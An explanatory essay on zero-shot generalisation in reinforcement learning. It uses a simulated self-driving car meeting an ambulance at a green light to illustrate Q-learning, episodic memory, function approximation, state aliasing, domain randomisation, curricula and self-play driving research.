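# How reinforcement learning agents handle situations they have never met: the self-driving car, the green light and the ambulance

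## The learning car, the green light and the ambulance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score highly. These agents have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, Go and many Atari video games, and engineers apply the same method to robots, energy storage and driving.

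An agent practises on a limited set of situations and then has to act in a world that holds others. The classic form of the problem assumes that the training and test environments are identical, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that much of the field's research has used benchmarks where this is true, and that the resulting agents do badly when the environment changes even slightly. "Zero-shot" in both titles means that the agent gets no practice in the new situation before it has to act there.

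Suppose a car learns to handle traffic lights in a simulator. The simulator adds ten points when the car crosses on green, subtracts a hundred when it crosses on red, and gives nothing for waiting. At first the car crosses and waits more or less at random. After thousands of approaches, it crosses promptly on green and stops at every red, and its makers put it on the road. It then reaches a crossing where its light is green, but an ambulance with its siren on is coming from the side through a red light. The car should wait, but waiting at a green light never earned it any points in the simulator.

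The story is an illustration and leaves out most of what a real vehicle carries. But real driverless cars have also met emergency vehicles, and some of these encounters have led to collisions or blockages.

### What the car learns

The state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. For the car, this might be the colour of the light, the distance to the line and its own speed, or it might be a whole camera image. The actions here are "go" and "wait". The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, in this case +10, −100 or 0. An episode is one approach to the crossing, from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods shrink later rewards a little before adding them. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, ten points one step from now count as 9 and ten points two steps from now count as 8.1,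 so the car gets a higher return if it doesn't delay at a green light.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A common way to get a good policy is to learn action values first. An action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and chooses well from then on. This differs from the reward. For example, the car gets no reward for rolling up to the line on green, but that action has a high value because a rewarded crossing usually follows. Once the action values are right, the agent just picks the action with the highest value.

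Q-learning, a method from 1989, learns these values with a one-line update after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s is the state, a the action the agent took, r the reward that followed and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest action value available in that next state. The discount factor γ is the 0.9 from above, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. The part in brackets is the error, the gap between the agent's old estimate and the one implied by the latest step.

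Suppose the car is a few metres short of a green light, its current value for "go" is 5, and it goes. It earns no reward yet, but reaches the line, where its best action has a value of 8. With α at 0.1, the new value is 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5), which is 5.22. A single step changes the value only slightly, but over thousands of steps the ten-point reward for crossing spreads to the earlier states that lead to it, until "go" has a value of 10 at the line and 9 one step before it.

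During practice the agent also picks some actions at random to find out what the alternatives lead to. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning reaches the correct values if the agent stores a separate value for every pair of state and action, keeps trying all the pairs, and reduces the learning rate suitably. This guarantee covers only pairs that the agent tries repeatedly, so it doesn't apply to a state the agent has never met.

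The update also can't help at the moment of the encounter, because it uses a reward that has already arrived. The car could learn from the ambulance only after driving out in front of it. Many driving agents use other algorithms, some of which adjust the policy directly, but they too improve only after the outcome.

### Why the practice takes place in simulation

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes somewhere. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that unconstrained trial and error on a real road may end in collisions or traffic offences. Our car learned that red means stop by running red lights, probably hundreds of them. In a simulator, running a red light only lowers the car's reward.

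Training a driving agent takes millions of interactions with the environment, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), so the field relies heavily on simulators. A car that passed fifty traffic lights a day would need almost 55 years to collect a million crossings. Developers can reduce early mistakes by having the agent copy human drivers first. The same review describes Waymo's BC-SAC, which began with imitation and added reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of real driving data. But imitation is also limited, because recorded drivers show what to do about ambulances only if they met some.

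Simulation also lets engineers stage events they might otherwise wait years to see. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) explains that generating critical events artificially has become a research topic because they are rare and expensive to collect on real roads. An engineer who thinks of the ambulance can send one through the simulated crossing as often as she likes.

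However, a simulator is a simplified copy of the real world. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that simulated tests tend to ignore errors in steering and braking, and so overstate the safety margin a car would have on the street. Researchers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

Kirk and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a policy that works without further training once the car leaves the simulator, though some researchers do work on agents that keep learning. First, even an agent that keeps learning must behave decently on its first day, or nobody could safely release it. Second, where safety matters, someone will have to verify or audit the policy at considerable expense, and probably do so again after each update.

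### Three meanings of "not seen before"

It is easy to say that the car has never seen this situation before. The phrase can mean three quite different things.

A situation can be new in the sense that the exact scene has never occurred before, which is true of nearly every camera frame. Tomorrow the same crossing will have a longer shadow across it and a different cyclist at the kerb. Even for a small black-and-white picture, 100 pixels each way with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. An agent that works from images therefore can't look up its action values in a table with one entry per state. It has to estimate them with a formula or a neural network, a technique called function approximation. It does this constantly and mostly without trouble, so this kind of novelty is no cause for alarm.

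It can also mean that the situation is a new draw from the training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent was trained on and how often each occurred. Suppose the simulator builds each crossing by picking a lane width, a traffic density, a time of day and a light cycle at random from fixed ranges. A new pick produces a crossing the car has never driven, but it comes from the same generator. Researchers often test agents like this. Procgen, for example, is a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard procedure as training on a fixed set of 200 levels, then measuring performance on the full range the program can produce. Handling a new level or crossing requires more of the agent than handling a new frame at a familiar crossing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, makes the same distinction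 between generalising across states within one environment and generalising across environments, and describes both as important.

Or it can mean that the situation lies outside that range. Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. For a car, this may be something ordinary, such as a city it never practised in, fog, or an unfamiliar road surface. The training survey warns that driving policies may degrade severely when engineers move them between cities, weather conditions or traffic cultures.

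Part of the difficulty is logical. Imagine two towns. In one, vehicles with sirens drive through red lights; in the other, the only vehicles with sirens are ice-cream vans, which stop at red. A simulator without sirens provides the same practice for both towns, so a car that learns only from that practice will respond to a siren the same way in both, and will be wrong in one of them. A better algorithm can't solve this unless someone has built in an assumption about sirens. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) makes the point more broadly, stating that generalising from only a few training contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information.

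Whether the ambulance is out-of-distribution depends on what the engineers simulated. If every simulated vehicle obeyed the lights, an ambulance running a red light could never appear in training, so it is out-of-distribution. If the engineers sent one through in every fiftieth approach, a car trained on 10,000 approaches has met about 200 of them. The ambulance on the real street is then little more than a new sample from the same distribution, apart from whatever the simulator got wrong about real streets.

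Other cases fall in between. Say the simulator does produce such ambulances, but only once in 100,000 approaches. A car that practises 10,000 times then has about a 90 per cent chance of never meeting one, even though the event belongs to the training distribution. The CARLA review (CARLA is a widely used driving simulator) notes that an agent meets only a fraction of rare cases in a finite training run, and can still behave unsafely when it meets one of the others. The definition of out-of-distribution therefore has to cover unlikely events as well as impossible ones, and it has no sharp boundary. Another in-between case is a simulator with plenty of ambulances, all of which wait at red lights. The car has then met both ambulances and green lights, but never the combination that requires it to wait.

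Whether a situation is out-of-distribution depends on the agent's training, so the same ambulance on the same street can be out-of-distribution for one car but not for another.

A situation can be out-of-distribution without being dangerous. The car may well have never seen a hot-air balloon drift over the crossing in simulation, but it should still go on green. A situation is novel, in the sense used here, if it differs from all the training situations in a way that matters for the right action. The ambulance makes the situation novel because it changes what the car should do, even though much of the scene stays the same, including the green light the car learned to respond to.

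### The generalisation gap

Researchers use the generalisation gap to measure how well learning carries over to new situations. The gap is the average return on training situations minus the average return on situations held back from training. In games, the held-back situations are levels; for the car, they would be crossings that the engineers used only for testing. If the car averages 9.5 points on its practice crossings and 8 on the held-out ones, the gap is 1.5.

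A small gap can be misleading. A car that acts at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is about zero. A test set that is easier than the training set also shrinks the gap without making the agent any better. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at performance on the test situations and using the gap as an additional measure. They think the gap is useful when an agent will be used somewhere unfamiliar. One may then prefer an agent with a smaller gap, even if its test score is lower, because its behaviour in training is a better guide to what it will do later.

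For the ambulance, the source of the held-out situations matters most. If the engineers generate 20,000 crossings, train the car on half and test it on the other half, the gap between training and test performance measures how well the car handles new crossings from the same generator. If that generator never produces an ambulance crossing on red, the gap can be zero even for a car that would drive in front of every such ambulance.

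Adding the ambulance to the test set may not reveal the failure, because the gap compares averages. Suppose the car earns its ten points on every practice crossing and on 9,999 of 10,000 test crossings, but hits an ambulance on the remaining one and loses a thousand points. The test average falls from 10 to about 9.9, and a gap of 0.1 looks excellent. To find the failure, the engineers would have to report the ambulance crossings separately, which they can do only if they have already thought of ambulances.

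There are three main views on the remedy. The first is that practice should be varied enough to include the ambulance or something close enough to it. The second is that the agent must detect when it has reached the limits of its experience, so that it can brake or call for a human. The third is that the agent needs knowledge from outside its trials, such as the fact that drivers give way to sirens. Which view is right depends on three disputed questions: whether more practice solves the problem, whether an agent can detect that a situation is new, and whether recognising an ambulance leads to the right action.

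## How remembered rewards are carried over to a new scene

When the ambulance comes through the crossing, the car has to act on the values it learned in the simulator. Those values depend on how the car organises its memory, so this section works through the same example with four kinds of memory.

Suppose the simulator gave +10 for going on green and −100 for going on red, as before, and now also −1 for stopping on green, to discourage needless stops. Stopping on red gave 0, and no ambulance ever appeared. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each approach as a single decision, so an action value is just the reward that usually follows the action.

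### Two tables

The simplest memory is a table with one row for each colour of light. After training, the green row holds 10 for "go" and −1 for "stop", and the red row holds −100 for "go" and 0 for "stop". When the ambulance arrives, the car looks up "green" and goes, because 10 is higher than −1. The table has no entry for ambulances, so the car can't distinguish this situation from the thousands of ordinary green lights it has met before.

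Now suppose the table has a row for each combination of light colour and whether an ambulance is present. Training fills in the two rows without an ambulance. The row "green, ambulance" keeps its initial values, usually zero for every action, so the car has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first action in the program's list. With this table, the program could detect that the situation is new by counting how often each row has been visited, but the row's values don't help the car choose an action.

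A finer table takes much more practice to fill in, though it may look safer. With the light colour and twenty yes-or-no details that could matter, such as an ambulance, a cyclist, rain or roadworks, the table has just over two million rows, and practice in one row changes none of the others. A car that has learned to go on green in dry weather would have to learn it again in the rain. Nearly every crossing would count as new, so a car that braked in every new situation would make little progress.

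### Averaging over similar scenes

Instead of insisting on an exact match, an agent can store the scenes it has met and estimate the value of a new one from those most like it. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent of this kind, modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory for single events. For each stored state and action, the memory holds the highest return the agent ever got after taking that action there. If the agent meets exactly the same state again, it uses the stored number. Otherwise it takes an average:

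Q(s, a) = (1/k) × ( Q(s₁, a) + Q(s₂, a) + … + Q(sₖ, a) )

Here s is the new state, s₁ to sₖ are the k stored states closest to it, and each Q on the right is the recorded return for action a in one of those stored states. Blundell and colleagues set k to 11 for Atari games and 50 for Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze world.

With k at 11, the eleven stored scenes closest to the ambulance crossing are all ordinary green crossings, at about the same speed and distance from the line. Going earned 10 in each of them, so its average is 10. The average for stopping is −1, so the car goes. The ambulance makes every stored scene a little more distant from the new scene, but this doesn't change the average.

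Giving the ambulance more weight would not fix this. No stored scene contains an ambulance, so the extra weight moves them all farther from the new scene without changing their order. Suppose the car records the light as 0 for green and 1 for red, and the ambulance as 0 for absent and 1 for present. A stored green crossing that otherwise matches the new scene is then at distance 1, and a stored red one is at distance √2, or about 1.4. If an engineer counts the ambulance as 100 instead of 1, the distances become 100 and about 100.005, so the green crossings are still the nearest.

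The extra weight does help if the memory ignores scenes that are too far away. *Continuous Episodic Control* (2022), a later method in the same family, discards neighbours beyond a distance threshold. With a threshold of 10 and the ambulance counted as 100, the car would have no neighbours left. As with the finer table, it would have a clear sign that the scene is new but no estimate to act on. With the ambulance counted as 1, all eleven neighbours would be within the threshold and the car would go. Someone has to choose both the threshold and the ambulance's weight before the car meets its first ambulance.

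Averaging over neighbours can work well. In Labyrinth, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the agent's look-ups found an exact match, compared with between about 10 and 60 per cent in the Atari games, so nearly all its estimates must have come from neighbours. The agent still learned quickly to collect apples, although a competing method eventually did better. Scenes that were close together in Labyrinth must therefore mostly have called for the same action, whereas at the ambulance crossing they call for different ones.

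Episodic memories also handle rare disasters badly. Blundell and colleagues note that a stored value can never fall, so the method is unsuitable where outcomes depend on chance. If the car's description of the scene left out the ambulance, a crash with a thousand-point penalty would leave the recorded +10 unchanged. Rare events can also be lost when memory is limited. In the version that *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, the agent drops the least updated entry when the table is full, and that is likely to be something like a single ambulance crossing from early in training. *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means* (2019) saves space by merging new states into clusters of existing ones, which could blend the ambulance crossing with similar but ordinary crossings.

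### A weighted sum

An agent can also discard the scenes and keep only a formula. This idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), in which a computer learned the game in two ways. In rote learning, the program saved board positions with their scores, eventually about 53,000 of them, and looked them up when they came up again. It learned to play very good openings and to recognise most winning and losing endings many moves in advance. Its middle game barely improved, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to get noticeably better.

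Samuel's program also used a method he called learning by generalisation, which adjusted the weights in a scoring formula with 16 terms, each measuring a property of the board. This version soon played a good middle game, where the number of possible positions is large. But its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Each method was strong roughly where the other was weak, and Samuel proposed combining them.

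The car can estimate its action values with a similar formula. The textbook section *RL with Generalization* describes the usual form, a sum of features with one weight each, plus a constant. For the car, it might look like this:

Q(s, a) = w₀ + w₁ × red + w₂ × ambulance

The feature "red" is 1 at a red light and 0 at a green one, and "ambulance" is 1 when an ambulance is present and 0 otherwise. There is one set of weights for "go" and another for "stop". After each approach, the agent corrects every weight for the action it took:

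wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × (value of feature i)

The error is the return the car received minus the return it had estimated, α is again the learning rate, and the feature for w₀ is always 1.

Suppose all the weights start at 0, α is 0.1, and the car's first approach is at a green light. The car goes and earns 10, so the error is 10. The constant weight w₀ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 1, which is 1. The other two features are 0, so their weights stay at 0. When the car later runs its first red light, the weight for "red" changes too. After thousands of approaches, the weights for "go" settle at 10 for the constant and −110 for "red", which gives 10 at a green light and −100 at a red one. The weights for "stop" settle at −1 for the constant and 1 for "red".

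The ambulance weight has not changed, because the car multiplied every correction to it by zero. When an ambulance appears, the estimate for going is 10 + (−110 × 0) + (0 × 1), which is 10. The estimate for stopping is −1, so the car goes. Samuel's program had a similar rule. When a position turned out better than its score had indicated, his revised procedure left the weights of all terms that were zero unchanged.

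The starting weight needn't be 0. If the programmer had drawn small random numbers and the ambulance weight for "go" had come out at −0.3, the estimate for going would be 9.7, and the car would still go. To make it stop, the ambulance would have to lower the estimate for going, relative to the estimate for stopping, by more than 11 points. A starting weight of −20 would do that, but it wouldn't reflect anything the car had learned about ambulances. An input for hot-air balloons with the same starting weight would stop the car just as reliably.

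In the simulator with plenty of ambulances, they all wait at their own red lights. The ambulance feature is often 1 in training, so its weight is corrected, but the car still earns 10 whenever it goes on green, and the weight settles at about 0. A weight of 0 can therefore mean that the car has never met an ambulance, or that it has met hundreds and they didn't affect its reward. The programmer could keep a separate count to tell these cases apart, but the formula gives the same estimate in both.

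### From the formula to neural networks

A neural network contains many weighted sums like this one, arranged in layers with a simple non-linear step between them. In the first layer, training still corrects each weight in proportion to its input. If a network has a separate input for ambulances and that input is always 0 during training, its weights stay at their starting values, which are usually small random numbers. The first ambulance therefore adds a small random amount to the sums, and the later layers, which were not trained on this addition, turn it into some change in the final estimate.

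A network that works from a camera has no separate input for an ambulance. The ambulance appears as a patch of pixels, and those same pixels took many different values during training. The result therefore depends on what the network learned from vans, shop fronts and sky. It might value "go" at 10, or much lower if white vans sometimes blocked the simulated road. Unlike the formula's result, this value can't be worked out by hand. The network will return a number for each action whether it trained on thousands of similar crossings or none, and the number alone doesn't show which. Checking that requires another method, such as comparing several networks that were trained separately (an ensemble).

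A network may also stop using information it has. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, explain that networks learn to ignore variables they don't need for estimating values and choosing the best actions. They demonstrate this with a small maze, where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start. It receives +1 for reaching the goal of that colour at the far end, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The signal appears only at the start, so the agent seems to need to remember it all the way.

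After some practice, the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward. It settles on one path for green and another for purple, so its position in the maze is enough to show where it should go. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average return fell.

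The agents in this maze had seen the signal, and at first they needed it. In earlier experiments on goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a wrong goal in a new situation), researchers had planted a misleading coincidence in the training environment, whereas these agents created one themselves by always taking the same two paths. The maze is tiny, and we can't tell from this result how often a driving network would do the same. But it does mean that giving the car an ambulance detector doesn't guarantee the trained network will use it. Suau and colleagues suggest some existing methods that may reduce the problem, and say they have no complete answer.

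### Generalising means ignoring differences

The colour table, the episodic memory and the formula all send the car across because they treat the ambulance crossing like an ordinary green one. But the car can use its experience only if they treat different scenes alike.

*Projective simulation with generalization* (Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues, 2015) also uses the example of a driver at traffic lights. The lights differ in shape and size, but the driver can ignore this because only the colour matters. An agent that generalises well has to group red signals together and recognise a new red signal as one of the group. It also has to connect each useful group to the right action, leave out useless groupings such as square signals, and be able to give up a grouping when the rules change.

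Projective simulation stores remembered inputs and actions as points in a network. An input sets off a random walk that ends at an action, and a reward strengthens the links the walk just followed. To generalise, the agent compares each new input with stored ones and adds a point for whatever they have in common. After seeing a green light with a left arrow and a green light with a right arrow, it adds a point for "green, any arrow". Rewards then strengthen the links from that point to the right action.

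Melnikov and colleagues devised a task that an agent can't learn without carrying rewards over to new scenes. The agent sees an arrow on a coloured background and earns a reward for moving in the arrow's direction, but the background colour is new every time. An agent that treats each picture as a separate state never sees the same state twice, so with two directions it stays at 50 per cent correct however long it practises. An agent with points such as "left arrow, any colour" reaches 62.5 per cent. It comes close to the best possible score if it repeats the random walk many times before each move and chooses the most frequent answer.

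In the driver task, the agent earned rewards for the first 1,000 steps by stopping at red and driving at green, whichever way the arrow on the light pointed. For the next 1,000 steps, the colours swapped meaning. After that, only the arrow mattered, with left meaning drive and right meaning stop. In the last phase, driving was always correct. The average reward dropped at each change, then recovered as the agent adapted.

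During the first phase, the agent had good reason to ignore the arrow, because the arrow had made no difference to the rewards. The agent could not tell from those rewards whether the arrow would matter later. When the arrow did begin to matter, the agent learned this because it kept acting and receiving rewards under the new rules. It had up to 1,000 steps to adjust, but the car at the crossing gets only one attempt.

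The same mechanism can make variety in training harmful. Suppose our car uses it and records the colour of the light and the type of vehicle on the side road. In training, these vehicles are cars, vans and lorries, and they all wait at their red light. The agent adds a point for "green, any vehicle" and builds a strong link from that point to "go". An ambulance is also a vehicle, so the agent connects it to this point too, and its experience with vans makes it more likely to go. If the simulator had contained only cars, the agent would have had no such point before the ambulance arrived and would have picked an action at random. From the extra variety, the car learned to ignore the type of vehicle, which was correct in every situation it practised.

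Researchers can't simply make agents generalise more. Kirk and colleagues argue that a change that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. For example, an agent that readily ignores unfamiliar details will cope well with a new kind of street lamp but badly with the ambulance.

### One representation for two situations

In the colour table, an ordinary green crossing and a green crossing with an ambulance are the same state. Researchers call this state aliasing, or perceptual aliasing. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) defines it as occurring when states of the environment look identical to the agent but require different actions.

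More experience doesn't solve this problem at any learning rate, because the two situations share a single value. Suppose the car with the colour table drives out in front of an ambulance and loses a thousand points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of going on green drops from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 10), which is −91. The car now prefers to stop at every green light, with or without an ambulance, until enough random tries bring the value back up. If the learning rate has already shrunk to 0.0001 when the car meets the ambulance, the value falls only to about 9.9, and the car keeps driving in front of ambulances.

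*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two methods from the early 1990s that tried to detect aliasing automatically. One identifies aliased states and avoids them, and the other builds a short-term memory to tell them apart. Both check whether Q-learning's corrections are positive or negative. If the same action in what seems to be the same state turns out sometimes better and sometimes worse than expected, the state may combine situations that differ in an important way. But every green crossing in the simulator gave the same reward, so there was no such conflict.

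The colour table even passes a formal test of whether a representation keeps enough information. Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if it predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full description of the state does. For our simplified car, the colour of the light meets this standard everywhere in the simulator but not on a street with ambulances, so engineers who ran the test only in the simulator would find nothing wrong.

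Aliasing can also arise inside a network whose input clearly shows the difference between two states. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) proposes that networks are prone to this when training adjusts the policy directly. If two states have the same best action, the network's output for both should be nearly the same, so training may lead it to represent them in nearly the same way. If this hypothesis is right, the car's network might merge an ordinary green crossing with one where an ambulance waits at its red light, because both call for "go". It would then lose information that it would need if the ambulance started to move.

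The finer table can have the same problem. Its "ambulance" key covers both an ambulance racing across the junction and one parked at the kerb. If the engineers add training with ambulances but don't separate these two cases, the car will again have one value for situations that require different actions.

### Similarity comes before novelty

Whether the car has seen the ambulance crossing before depends on what counts as the same scene. The scene is old in the colour table and new in the finer table. In the episodic memory, it is some distance from the nearest stored scene, and that distance could be 1 or 100 depending on the units the engineer chooses.

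The averaging formula of Blundell and colleagues assumes a measure of distance between states, and they note that the choice of measure can be critical when the agent meets new states. Comparing raw pixels is often a poor choice. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a distant ambulance might cover 300 pixels, while the shadow of a passing cloud changes 3,000. The shadow then counts as the bigger change, although it doesn't affect what the car should do. Blundell and colleagues make the same point about lighting and surface textures in Labyrinth.

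*Model-Free Episodic Control* tested two ways of turning each picture into a short list of numbers before measuring distances. One was a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between the original pictures. The other was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures, trained on a million frames from an agent acting at random. The choice made little difference in most of the Atari games. The learned compression did noticeably worse in *Frostbite*, and the paper suggests that this was because the random agent never got far in the game, so its frames were poor training data. A compression network trained on streets without ambulances could have a similar weakness, since it would not have had to learn to preserve the differences between an ambulance and a van.

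Projective simulation also needs this kind of decision. Melnikov and colleagues assume that the input already comes in categories, such as colour and direction, and that the rewards depend on these categories. The agent learns which categories matter but doesn't invent them. The researchers could give the agent many more categories to be safe, but the number of possible groupings can grow exponentially with the number of categories, and the agent has to explore these groupings to find the useful ones.

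Samuel had a related problem in 1959. His program chose its 16 terms from a list of 38 he had supplied, and he reported finding no satisfactory way for it to generate terms itself. In a footnote he linked the philosophical side of machine learning to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book about why past cases should support one rule rather than another that fits them equally well. The car has the same problem in the two towns, where its practice fits both rules about sirens. An engineer who adds an ambulance category, or makes flashing blue lights count for more than shadows, supplies part of the missing assumption.

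## The view that varied enough practice will cover the unexpected

An engineer who adds an ambulance category to the car's inputs has to guess in advance which detail will matter. Supporters of wider training would rather vary the situations the car trains on. If the simulator produces so many kinds of crossing that they include an ambulance running a red light, the car can learn from its own rewards that ambulances matter.

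The car needs to practise with vehicles that run red lights at enough different angles and speeds for the real ambulance to fall within that range, even if the simulator never included that exact ambulance. Simulated practice also deals with the two towns, because a simulator in which vehicles with sirens cross on red gives the car different practice from one full of ice-cream vans.

### Randomising the simulator

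Domain randomisation means drawing the simulator's settings, such as the brightness of the sky or the grip of the tyres, at random for each episode. The car will soon lose points for any habit that works with only one setting.

Varying the physics at random during training can decide whether a policy works at all outside the simulator it was trained in. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which the policy couldn't observe. Policies trained without these factors steered too much or too little in the CARLA simulator and made no meaningful progress. Of the policies trained with them, the one with the higher completion rate completed between 67 and 84 per cent of its routes on average,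 depending on the benchmark.

At our crossing, the engineers could randomise the ambulance's direction and speed, whether its siren is on, and whether a building hides it. Four directions, ten speeds and the two yes-or-no settings give 160 combinations, before the program varies the weather or the other traffic.

Procedural generation builds whole scenes from parts according to rules. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from the company Applied Intuition that takes only the road layout from recorded driving. A program adds parked vehicles, roadworks, crashed cars and pedestrians who step out between crossings, in a different mix each time. In the default training set-up, the traffic light at each stop line changes independently of the others, so two conflicting directions can have green at once. A car that trains there will meet cross traffic at its own green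 light, so it can't assume that green means the way is clear.

The resulting policy learned without any human driving data. It scored 70.87 out of 100 on InterPlan, a test of rare situations such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the generated scenes, and note that InterPlan's situations resemble the ones the policy had practised. The result is therefore good evidence that practising rare events helps with those events, but weaker evidence about events that nobody generated. Their list of generated road users includes buses, trucks and construction workers, but no emergency vehicles.

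### Why variety can favour a general rule

If a simulator has only one ambulance scene, in which the ambulance always comes from the left, past a bakery, a network can avoid the crash by braking whenever it sees the bakery. This shortcut stops working if the simulator puts the ambulance in 10,000 streets and also shows each street without one. To keep relying on landmarks, the network would need a separate exception for every combination of street and ambulance. A rule such as "brake if something on the side road isn't slowing down" takes the same number of weights for ten streets as for ten thousand.

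Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, whether or not this produces understanding. A step towards the shared rule reduces the error in thousands of scenes at once, while a step towards one exception helps in only one. As the number of scenes grows, memorising them takes more adjustment than learning the rule does for the same reduction in error.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, for example, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only about 50,000 adjustable numbers on 10,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. Each scene lasts 91 time steps, so even one car per scene would produce 910,000 moments, far too many for the network to store a separate answer for each. The network reached 99.84 per cent of its goals in the training scenes and 99.81 per cent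 in 10,000 scenes it had not trained on.

The researchers then took 13 scenes and moved the goals behind the cars, where fewer than 2 per cent of training goals had been. The success rate fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent, then returned to 100 per cent after 15 minutes of extra practice on those same scenes. Supporters of varied practice can fairly say that a known gap takes little extra training to fill, but someone had to find this one first. The simulations also left out traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists.

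The simplest rule that fits the practice may also differ from the one the engineers intended. If every simulated ambulance speeds through on red and every other vehicle stops, "brake for ambulances" and "brake for anything approaching without slowing down" earn the same return. They lead to different actions when an ambulance is parked at the kerb or a lorry's brakes fail, so the simulator needs to include those cases for training to distinguish the rules.

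### Choosing what to practise next

Purely random variation wastes a lot of practice, because after a while the car can handle most random crossings easily. A curriculum focuses practice on scenarios the car can almost handle.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a map of scenarios with links from easier to harder ones. For our car, the first scenario might be an ambulance that is visible from far away with its siren on. In the second, a building hides the ambulance until late, and in the third the siren is also off. The agent practises a scenario until its average return reaches a threshold, then moves on to a harder one. If the agent still fails after a set number of attempts, the program abandons that sequence and starts another from an easy scenario.

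Once the agent has explored widely, the program concentrates on scenarios where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. The ideal measure is regret, the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. Since nobody knows the best possible return in advance, Liu and Chen instead measure how far recent outcomes exceeded the agent's estimates. If the car's estimated return at the blind crossing is −50 and it sometimes gets +10, the scenario scores high because the car has begun to find a better way of driving. The scenario scores low if the car crashes every time and its estimates already predict the crash.

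They report better generalisation than earlier methods, including uniform randomisation, in grid mazes and with a simulated two-legged walker. Neither task resembles traffic. A curriculum can also select only from scenarios that the engineers' chosen changes can produce. If those changes only add obstacles to a street, the car will never train with a siren.

### Letting the other drivers learn

In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself, so its partners and opponents improve as it does. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go this way. In self-play for driving, the other vehicles at the crossing use the same policy as our car.

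The largest published demonstration comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow, which puts up to 150 road users on randomly stretched and flipped versions of eight maps. The reward includes terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and obeying red lights, and each driver gets its own random weights for these terms. A driver with a small penalty for running red lights will tend to run them. Each driver observes its own weights but not the others', so it has to cope with other drivers whose habits it doesn't know.

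A car in Gigaflow will sometimes have a green light while another vehicle runs a red, though nobody scripted this. An ambulance running a red light moves in much the same way, so the car might well brake for it without ever having met one. This is probably the best argument for the view, because the useful practice came from a general source of variety, without anyone having to plan for ambulances.

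However, the argument is limited by what the policy can detect. Gigaflow's policy receives the size, position, direction and speed of nearby vehicles, but no sirens or flashing lights. Once an ambulance running a red light is in view, the policy could avoid it as it would any other vehicle. But it couldn't respond to a siren behind a building, or distinguish an ambulance behind it, for which it should pull over, from any other large vehicle.

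A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. The program discards up to 80 per cent of the experience, mostly routine driving whose outcome the agent already predicts well.

The policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded real driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise and four to pedestrians who walked into the car. In the other two, another road user had disobeyed a traffic light. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that even after all this practice, the policy could still crash in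 the kind of conflict our car faces.

In a separate test with every driver set to be careful, the policy averaged 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The paper cites an average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. These figures are hard to compare because the simulated drivers shared the road with cautious copies of themselves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues concede that all their work took place in simulation and largely left out perception, the step from camera images to a list of vehicles, and they make no claim about real roads.

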